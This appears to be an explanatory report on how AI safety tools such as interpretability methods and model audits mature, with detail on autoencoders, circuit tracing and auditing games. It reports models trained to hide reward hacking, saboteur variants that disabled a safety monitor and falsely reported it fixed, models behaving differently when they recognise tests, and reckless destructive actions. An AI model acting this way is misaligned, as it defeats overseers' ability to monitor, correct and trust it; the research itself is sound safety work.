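# How long AI safety tools such as interpretability and auditing take to mature

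## The tools, and what it means for one to be mature

AI safety tools are methods for checking whether an AI system, or the company behind it, is as safe as its developer says. They are needed because of how companies make modern AI. A company trains a large language model (a program that produces text and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer) by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output scores well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so nobody can determine it by reading the code. The company may say, and sincerely believe, that its model has no hidden goals, but still have no dependable way to show this.

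*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) framed the problem in terms of "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. It compared AI with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. The paper recommended work on interpretability, third-party auditing and measuring computing power, and researchers are still developing all three.

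### Three families of tools

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each step, called activations, and researchers try to work out what they represent. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits the activations into many patterns, called features, that each represent a recognisable concept. The claims at stake are about what produces the model's output, for example that the model is not pursuing a goal it never mentions, or that its good behaviour is not limited to situations it recognises as tests.

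Audits come in two kinds. A model audit investigates one model for hidden goals, dangerous abilities or other flaws, using interpretability or any other method that works. A company audit examines the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. This includes checking how the company guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Parts of such audits already happen. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed a claim by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support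 the claim.

The third family of tools verifies how computing power is used. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, so how those chips are used is evidence of what their owner is doing. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed security features for AI chips and precise accounting of the computing power a project uses. Such tools could help a company back up a statement about where its resources go, or let two rival states check that neither is training a model beyond an agreed limit. In the second case, the checker is an adversary, which changes what the tool has to withstand.

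### A ladder of maturity

A tool is mature when it gives results that others can rely on for a stated decision, at a known error rate. Five rungs lead there:

1. The tool works on a small model in a laboratory.
2. It works on a frontier model, one of the most capable models existing at the time.
3. It finds known flaws at a measured rate. The measurement usually comes from planted-flaw tests, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether auditors find it.
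4. It still works when the model or the developer has a reason to hide something.
5. Outsiders use it routinely and follow a standard procedure.

For hardware, a single device on a test bench corresponds to the small model, and a working data centre to the frontier model.

A tool can reach the second rung with one good demonstration. The third requires quantitative results, and so far the samples are small. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes an automated audit that identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases where researchers had instructed an older Claude model to act strangely. With only ten cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. *AuditBench* (2026) has a larger set of 56 models, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. Even a perfect score on all 56 would not quite establish, with 95% confidence, that a tool misses fewer than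 one flaw in twenty. That would take 59 independent successes without a miss, and results on these models are not fully independent because many of them share a behaviour.

The rate also depends heavily on who made the test models and how. In *AuditBench*, results on models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents often failed to carry over to models that learned it from example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a test model stated its planted bias and how well an auditor did using conversation alone, so any auditor will look better on test models that often state their biases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether a tool's measured benefit transfers to flaws that arise naturally, which are the ones people worry about.

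There is even less evidence for the fourth rung. *Pando* (2026) used 720 small models, each trained to follow a randomly drawn decision rule, to test when access to a model's internals helps if its own explanations reveal nothing. Auditing could remain difficult even in that favourable setting. Only one of Anthropic's major exercises involved extensive work to make the planted trait hard to discover, and it used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. Deception by the developer is a separate problem. The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues sorts company audits into four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

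### Where NASA's scale fits badly

Engineers judge how ready a technology is on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. At TRL 1, someone proposes a practical use for a finding of basic science, and at TRL 9 the technology is in operation as part of a larger system. The *TRA Guide* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) places laboratory demonstrations around TRL 4 and the demonstration of a system in a relevant environment at TRL 6, the minimum GAO expects before product development begins.

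The first rung of the ladder is roughly TRL 4, the second is roughly TRL 6, and the fifth looks like TRL 9. The fourth has no real counterpart because it involves an opponent, while a TRL records what a technology, such as a fuel cell, has done and under what conditions.

The bigger mismatch is that the AI models these tools test keep changing. NASA's example of a technology that matured quickly is the chevron, a saw-toothed edge that makes jet engines quieter. It went from concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace that one NASA manager called "almost meteoric", and the basic technology of jet engines stayed the same throughout. By contrast, Anthropic's risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by July 24 its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8.

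Under NASA's systems engineering handbook, a proven technology that moves to a new architecture and a new environment drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5, at least at first. Engineers may then raise it to 6 or 7 if the new setting is close enough to the old one. Taken literally, this rule would send interpretability tools back to TRL 5 several times a year.

Developers already make judgement calls about whether a new model is "close enough". The Opus 5 system card relied on Anthropic's earlier finding that another model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend). Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying properties. However, anything missed in the first model's assessment carries over to a conclusion based on it. In a later system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment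 risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

Maturity scales made for AI do not obviously help with safety tools. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) merges three existing frameworks into a nine-level scale, with limits for things like data quality and algorithmic maturity. But it grades AI technologies, not the tools for checking them, and none of its listed limits concerns a target that keeps changing or someone trying to defeat the test.

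### One method, three decisions

Nobody can say when interpretability will be mature without first naming the decision the tool is supposed to support. Sources in several fields make the same point. NASA's handbook warns that an environment relevant to one application may be irrelevant to another. For robots and self-driving cars, *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls precise requirements a necessary prerequisite to verification. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that every safety claim should be tied to the level at which researchers gathered the evidence, since testing a model's answers does not test the deployed system.

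How mature a tool looks can depend on what is measured. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a rebuilt activation *ĥ*. The pair is trained to minimize the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the average of that distance to the average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether the description is true, and often it isn't.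 *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, cites accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 version of 64% for statements about a text's theme and 24% for statements about details.

That is good enough for debugging, where the tool only has to suggest where to look and staff can check the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user spoke Russian well before anything in the question pointed that way. Staff guessed that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated only the questions into English, and they found such conversations when they looked. If the lead had been false, they would have spent some time searching for nothing.

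A release decision requires grounds for believing that a problem is absent, which are harder to establish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in audits before release, and it picked up signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests as tests without saying so. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, 7 of which contained no stated recognition. On another evaluation, the method found less recognition than the model had openly written down, apparently because the team could sample only fifty points in each long response. They say that the percentages are uncalibrated. They also ran a planted-flaw test in which the method helped an automated auditor find the root cause, but the test used a variant of Haiku 3.5. Anthropic judged that its interpretability work on Opus 4.6 as a whole would likely have caught misaligned goals active in many contexts, but probably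 not ones that appear only in special circumstances. For release decisions, the method has reached the second rung and part of the third, and it is reasonable to use it alongside other evidence.

Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy models with some dangerous trait, and each wants to inspect the other's models. Like most interpretability methods, this one needs the model's weights and activations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats this as a barrier even for ordinary researchers, because the models of most concern are proprietary. The inspected state could keep its weights private and train the autoencoder itself, but then the inspector would have to trust the descriptions. The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggest that this would be unwise. Using a small open model, the experimenters began training from descriptions that they had asked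 Claude to make false. The finished autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The normal one also did badly, at about 92%. The variance explained is the score an inspector could most easily check, but it is almost no guide to whether the descriptions are honest. In a companion experiment, training quickly removed a slogan planted in every description, so inserting a chosen message may be harder than producing nonsense. All these results come from one small model, and the method has barely begun to mature as a way to verify a treaty.

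### Where the time goes

The total wait for a tool has four parts. The first is research, which runs from the idea to a version that works on a current model. Two researchers described a design similar to natural language autoencoders in 2023, and the frontier-scale version appeared in May 2026, between two and a half and three and a half years later, though the actual work may have taken much less time. The second part is validation, which establishes the tool's error rate under conditions like those of real use and tends to lag. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on keeping the plans of AI agents safe and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, each resting on one or two studies.

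Standardisation means agreeing on a procedure and on who is competent to carry it out. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to oversee them. Adoption is the time until companies, governments and insurers routinely use the result. Developers now mostly grant deep access through one-off contracts, and they can influence what an assessor examines and publishes.

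The parts can overlap, and companies often adopt a tool before anyone has validated it, as the release audits show. For serious decisions, institutions try to make the parts happen in order. GAO describes development programmes as phases separated by gates, where managers must produce documented evidence before they commit more money.

Serial time limits how far money can speed up any of this. It is calendar time that extra people or funds cannot shorten, because each step must wait for the one before. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a self-driving car have fewer than one accident per million hours, and note that collecting enough real-world data would mean running unverified cars for a long time. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without an accident. Driving around the clock, one car would need about 340 years and a thousand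 cars would need 125 days, so money can remove nearly all of that wait. But if a car crashes on day 100 and the engineers change the software, the count starts again. A second fleet could not have run the new trial in advance, because nobody yet knew what to change.

If *s* is the serial time and *p* is the work that *n* teams can share equally, the wait is *s* + *p*/*n*. With two years of serial time and six of shareable work, ten teams cut the wait from eight years to 2.6, and a hundred teams cut it only to about 2.1. Building more test models belongs mostly in *p*, while retesting after a failure and waiting to see whether an audit's verdict held up in use belong in *s*.

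Part of an AI tool's validation must also be repeated for each new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". If revalidating a tool takes eight months and a new model replaces the old one every five, the tool never has a valid error rate for the model in use, unless its makers can show that the old results still apply.

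## Interpretability: progress so far and what slows it

Researchers used to apply interpretability methods to a model only after its release. Anthropic ran its newest method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model, so new tools now reach frontier models with almost no delay. Most of the remaining wait is for a measured error rate. Researchers have introduced a new leading method roughly once a year since 2023, and they have to measure each one's error rate from scratch.

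| Date | Step | Model it reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | Single neurons that respond to one concept | Image models |
| 2021–2022 | Copying mechanisms, and superposition as the reason most neurons look jumbled | Small language models |
| October 2023 | Sparse autoencoders recover readable features | A language model with one layer |
| May 2024 | More than 30 million features | Claude 3 Sonnet |
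| March 2025 | Circuit tracing | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| May 2026 | Descriptions of activations in plain language | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| October 2026 | Direct reading of neurons, without a second network | Models of up to trillions of parameters |

### From neurons to features

A neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Amodei, who worked alongside early interpretability research at Google and OpenAI and then as head of Anthropic, recounts its history in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Between 2014 and 2020, Chris Olah and others found neurons in image models that responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels. They could also see how some of these neurons were connected. For example, the car neuron responded when wheel neurons were active below the body of a car.

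Language models were harder to interpret. In 2021 the Anthropic team found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, along with some neurons it could interpret, but the vast majority of neurons responded to a mixture of unrelated words. The team attributed this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

Two neurons are enough to show how superposition could work. Their outputs can be treated as coordinates in a plane, with three concepts represented by three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each concept is the dot product of the activation with that concept's arrow. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so discarding negative readings gives the right answer. If two concepts are present, their readings are each 0.5 and the third is −1,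 which still identifies the right pair but understates their strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, since each neuron's output depends on at least two of the three concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this mixing. Training and using one goes as follows:

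1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation *h* at a chosen layer for each piece of text.
2. Multiply *h* by a matrix of learned weights, add a constant and set negative results to zero. This gives a list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, … that is much longer than the list of neurons.
3. Rebuild the activation as *ĥ* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the direction that belongs to feature *i* and *b* is a constant.
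4. Adjust all the weights to minimise ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises the use of many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but a worse reconstruction.
5. Have another AI model read the passages where each feature is strongest and propose a label.

Researchers can then test a label by turning the feature up inside the model. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

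Anthropic's technical report of May 2024 described an autoencoder with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of them never became active on a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features found in the model includes the inactive ones. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was missing. OpenAI gave a more informative measure the same year by replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the lost information clearly mattered to its performance.

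### How a circuit trace works

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the answer, so researchers use circuit tracing to follow the influence from prompt to output. They first train a replacement for part of the model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the model's layers will compute from its input instead of rebuilding that input. They then run one prompt and add back everything the replacement got wrong as "error" terms, so that the replacement matches the model exactly on that prompt. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words each step draws on. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant. Calculating these effects for every pair gives a large graph. Software removes the weak links, and a person groups similar features and reads the remaining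 paths.

When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to produce "Austin". A graph like this is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the real model. To test this one, Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

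The Anthropic team reported in March 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed several hours to work out a graph, even for prompts of a few dozen words. The researchers picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure can't serve as an error rate. By design, the method also leaves the error terms unexplained and, because it freezes attention, can't show why the model attended to one word over another.

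Researchers have since used circuit tracing to check findings from other methods. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at a case where a rigged calculator returned 492 and the model told the user 491, the correct answer, without mentioning the discrepancy. Plain-language descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer before calling the tool. A circuit trace supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" outweighed the one for the tool's result.

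### Probes and the turn to pragmatism

Also in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison that considerably damaged the reputation of sparse autoencoders. It compared them with linear probes, about the simplest tool in the field, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Given examples labelled harmful and harmless, a probe learns a single direction *w* and flags a prompt if *w*·*h* is above a threshold.

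The team compared ordinary probes with detectors that could use only an autoencoder's features, and tested both on kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on these unfamiliar prompts. The feature-based detectors could fit familiar data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, where readable concepts were supposed to help. Autoencoders trained specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

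The comparison favoured the probes in one respect, because the team had labelled examples of what it wanted to find. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would mainly help by revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but the results there are not encouraging either. In the planted-flaw test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a model had learned dozens of odd habits that all served one hidden motive. Autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive, and they did not reliably improve the auditor's success rate.

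By December 2025 DeepMind's team had changed course more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, team leader Neel Nanda and six others, described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that stand directly in the way of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress empirically. A more complete map of a model used to count as progress in itself, but now it has to help with a task, and a probe that needs little compute may do that task better.

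Anthropic's team, which had done much of the older work, has moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI models have caused real incidents, including attacks on live computer systems, and investigators need to find out why.

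These changes will probably bring tools that help with debugging and monitoring sooner, but they may delay a tool that could show that a flaw is absent, since that was the main appeal of a complete map.

### Descriptions in plain language

Natural language autoencoders, the main new method of 2026, suit the pragmatic approach because their output is already text. However, their training score does not require that text to be readable.

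The autoencoder's text is readable because of how its training began. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both halves of the autoencoder on short summaries of text snippets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries as guesses at what a language model would be attending to. In early experiments without this step, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

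The descriptions contain real information about the model. When Opus 4.6 began a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. The researchers edited the description to make the rhyme about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time.

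Individual statements in the descriptions are much less dependable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a separate AI judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim with no support in the text might still reflect something the model expected to come next, so these percentages don't exactly measure how often the descriptions misreport the model's internal state, but they are too high for anyone to rely on a single sentence.

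More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

They also found that the score fails to reward some true statements. Activations and reconstructions both have length one, so the lowest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description *z* is 2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖, where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The true statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best possible error is 2, the same as with no description,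 and training gives the verbalizer no credit for the statement. They propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for helping to remove noise from an activation, and this statement would help do that. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think it would be a mistake to give up on the complete map. A description shows what an activation contains at one point, but not the procedure the model is following. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though methods that take its computations apart could detect it. Amodei, who expected success within five to ten years,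 wants something like a brain scan that would catch a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. It is hard to see how separate detectors for known problems could do the same.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an image model called InceptionV1, where one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata had worked on InceptionV1 and found the evidence convincing at the time. He now attributes these results to flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the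 last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He extends the argument to language models and proposes studying neurons directly instead of through an autoencoder.

*I Can See Everything*, a review of the work and the reactions to it, reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output, counted separately) had one main function, often with smaller related ones. The review considers the work important but says excited readers were wrong to treat the jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable as a like-for-like comparison. Interpretability researchers were generally less enthusiastic about the work than people outside the speciality. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* says Cammarata may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means, and that the field is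 still very far from a solution.

Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, knowing the main function of 90% of neurons would still leave much to learn about how millions of them combine to produce a lie. But it would let researchers say what fraction of a model they had examined, since anyone with access to its weights can count its neurons. Researchers haven't been able to do this because nobody knows how many features a model has, and that has held the field back.

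### Would it find deception?

The hope behind much of this work is that a deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear but would have trouble disguising its internal computations. Nanda used to accept this argument, and in 2025 he explained why he no longer did. He thinks that, on current lines of research, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will give highly reliable protection (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome) against a superintelligent system.

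His central difficulty is showing that a model is not deceptive. Finding a mechanism for deception would be good evidence that a model is deceptive, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the tools miss things. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules as well as cleaner structure, and it is unclear whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. A capable enough model might even learn to compute in ways that the tools cannot read.

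Nanda still wants the research to continue, because an imperfect check is useful if it catches problems that other checks miss. Rough arithmetic supports both parts of his view. If behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in five and interpretability independently misses half, together they miss one in ten, a worthwhile improvement. Reducing the miss rate to one in a thousand using only checks that each catch half the cases would take about ten independent checks. Real checks miss some of the same cases, so more would be needed.

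He is not very confident about the long run, partly because large numbers of AI researchers could change the field in ways he can't predict. His argument is also consistent with interpretability doing a lot of good on systems short of superintelligence, which may be much easier to check.

### What takes the time

The lack of ground truth is the obstacle that money does least to remove. Researchers have no independent way to confirm what an activation means, so they look for indirect checks. To test whether plain-language descriptions reveal a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, adjusted the model's internal representation of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Each change should raise or lower that awareness, and the measurements generally moved as expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*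 (2026) reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. These results are decent evidence that the method detects something real, but they can't show how many cases it misses.

More funding can pay for more experiments like these and more models with planted flaws, but it can't easily supply naturally occurring flaws with known causes. Those cases would show whether results on planted flaws carry over, and they become available when something goes wrong and an investigation finds the cause. The incidents that Lindsey describes may therefore be some of the best validation material the field has had. Because researchers can't schedule such incidents, this part of the wait mostly can't be shortened by doing more work in parallel.

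The number of features is an easier problem. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cover at most 3%. AI models can label the features, and at an assumed cost of one cent each, a billion labels would cost $10 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. Finding the features is harder than labelling them. A large share of the features in the 2024 autoencoder were inactive, which suggests that a bigger dictionary gives diminishing returns unless the training method also improves. A concept that appears very rarely in the training text may never get a feature, and enlarging the dictionary doesn't reveal which concepts are still missing. Olah has suggested that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

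More money helps with scaling more directly than with any other obstacle here. Training the main stage of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that cost about $1,700. Training one for a frontier model costs far more. The variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount, and ten times that gain takes about a thousand times the steps.

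The method also takes a lot of computing power. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. In practice, researchers describe only a sample of the activations, which means they can miss things. If signs of test awareness appear in 1% of a long response, 50 random samples will miss them all about 60% of the time. If they appear in 5%, the chance of missing them all is about 8%. More computing power would help, but it might not fully solve the problem. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no sign of awareness in the descriptions, even right next to a passage where the model had written that it might be being tested.

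The last obstacle is that much of the work must be redone for each new model. A verbalizer is trained for one particular model. An outside auditor is likely to receive a fine-tuned copy (one given further training), and according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new verbalizer for every copy would cost more than the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of a model but did not study it carefully. Anthropic usually builds the autoencoder for a frontier model from an early snapshot, which gives it a head start.

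Small choices, such as which layer of the model to read, can also make a method fail. In the planted-flaw test, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that named the hidden motive. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though its descriptions often mentioned the individual habits. A team working on a new model may not know in advance which layer to read.

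Retraining seems to take days or weeks, and more chips can shorten it. Revalidation takes longer, so better evidence about transfer would save more time than faster training. Collecting that evidence will take several generations of models.

### What system cards take from it

Developers already use interpretability in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Its most distinctive contribution is evidence on whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, which the model's answers alone cannot show as directly. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early example, the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some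 cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so test awareness accounted for only some of its improvement.

The 2026 cards also use internal evidence to qualify the results of behavioural tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on the model's internals, about four of more than 200 pages, under a heading on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Anthropic also reports there that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which makes an independent source of evidence more valuable.

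By November the problem had grown. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic said this made behaviour in real use harder to predict, but still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It based that assessment on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, as well as interpretability.

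Even much better interpretability tools may belong in a supporting role. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about a model's internals should inform deployment decisions but not settle them. It cites a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. An inspector who looked only at the internals would have concluded that the model contained the hazard information, but a patient could still have received the wrong advice.

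## Model audits: progress so far and what slows it

Within a couple of hours, an auditor using current methods can identify a model that openly sabotages its developer. But auditors still miss most flaws in models carefully trained to hide them, and there are too few varied test models to show that any method has a low miss rate. Some tests have also become less reliable because newer models more often recognise that they are in a test.

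### How an audit runs

An audit starts with a question and a level of access. The hardest questions are open-ended, such as whether a model has any hidden goal, because the auditor does not know what to look for. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also read or alter its activations. Some auditors can also search the training data.

Whatever the access, much of the work consists of producing conversations and reading them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates most of this:

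1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a plain description of a scenario. In one example, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator and leaves a memo among the files, according to which managers will shut down AI systems that favour expensive treatments. The researcher wants to know whether the model under test will disable the monitoring.
2. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the target model. It writes the user's messages, invents files and software tools, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach.
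3. A judge model picks out quotations from the transcript as evidence, then scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
4. People read the most worrying transcripts and revise the seed instructions.

The scores are useful for comparing models but mean little on their own, since they depend on the choice of scenarios. Anthropic also found slight signs that some judges favour models from their own family. A bad score isn't always evidence of a bad motive. In scenarios about whistleblowing, models sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They may have been responding to how the story was structured.

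Petri is already in routine use. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made it a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI company. Petri has been adopted much faster than it has been validated, and nobody knows how often it misses a real flaw.

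### What auditors find when someone plants a flaw

Most planted-flaw tests are auditing games, in which the auditors do not know what flaw another team has planted. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high marks by exploiting weaknesses in the system that grades its answers. Researchers had also trained it to keep this secret. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%, and all four were searching for the same flaw.

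People who have learned the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can play the same game many times from an identical start. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single investigator agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would succeed at least once about 43% of the time, so pooling did about as well as making four attempts and always recognizing a correct answer among them.

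A second agent had the easier task of writing a test for a behaviour that a researcher had already named. It distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The investigator's results may overstate how well it works, since its developers used the 2025 game both to improve it and to test it.

In January 2026 Anthropic tested a light version of its pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign variants. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the service was fixed. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified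 all five models correctly.

On its own, Petri flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, obscured the evidence. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the worst transcripts. This was also an easy case, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

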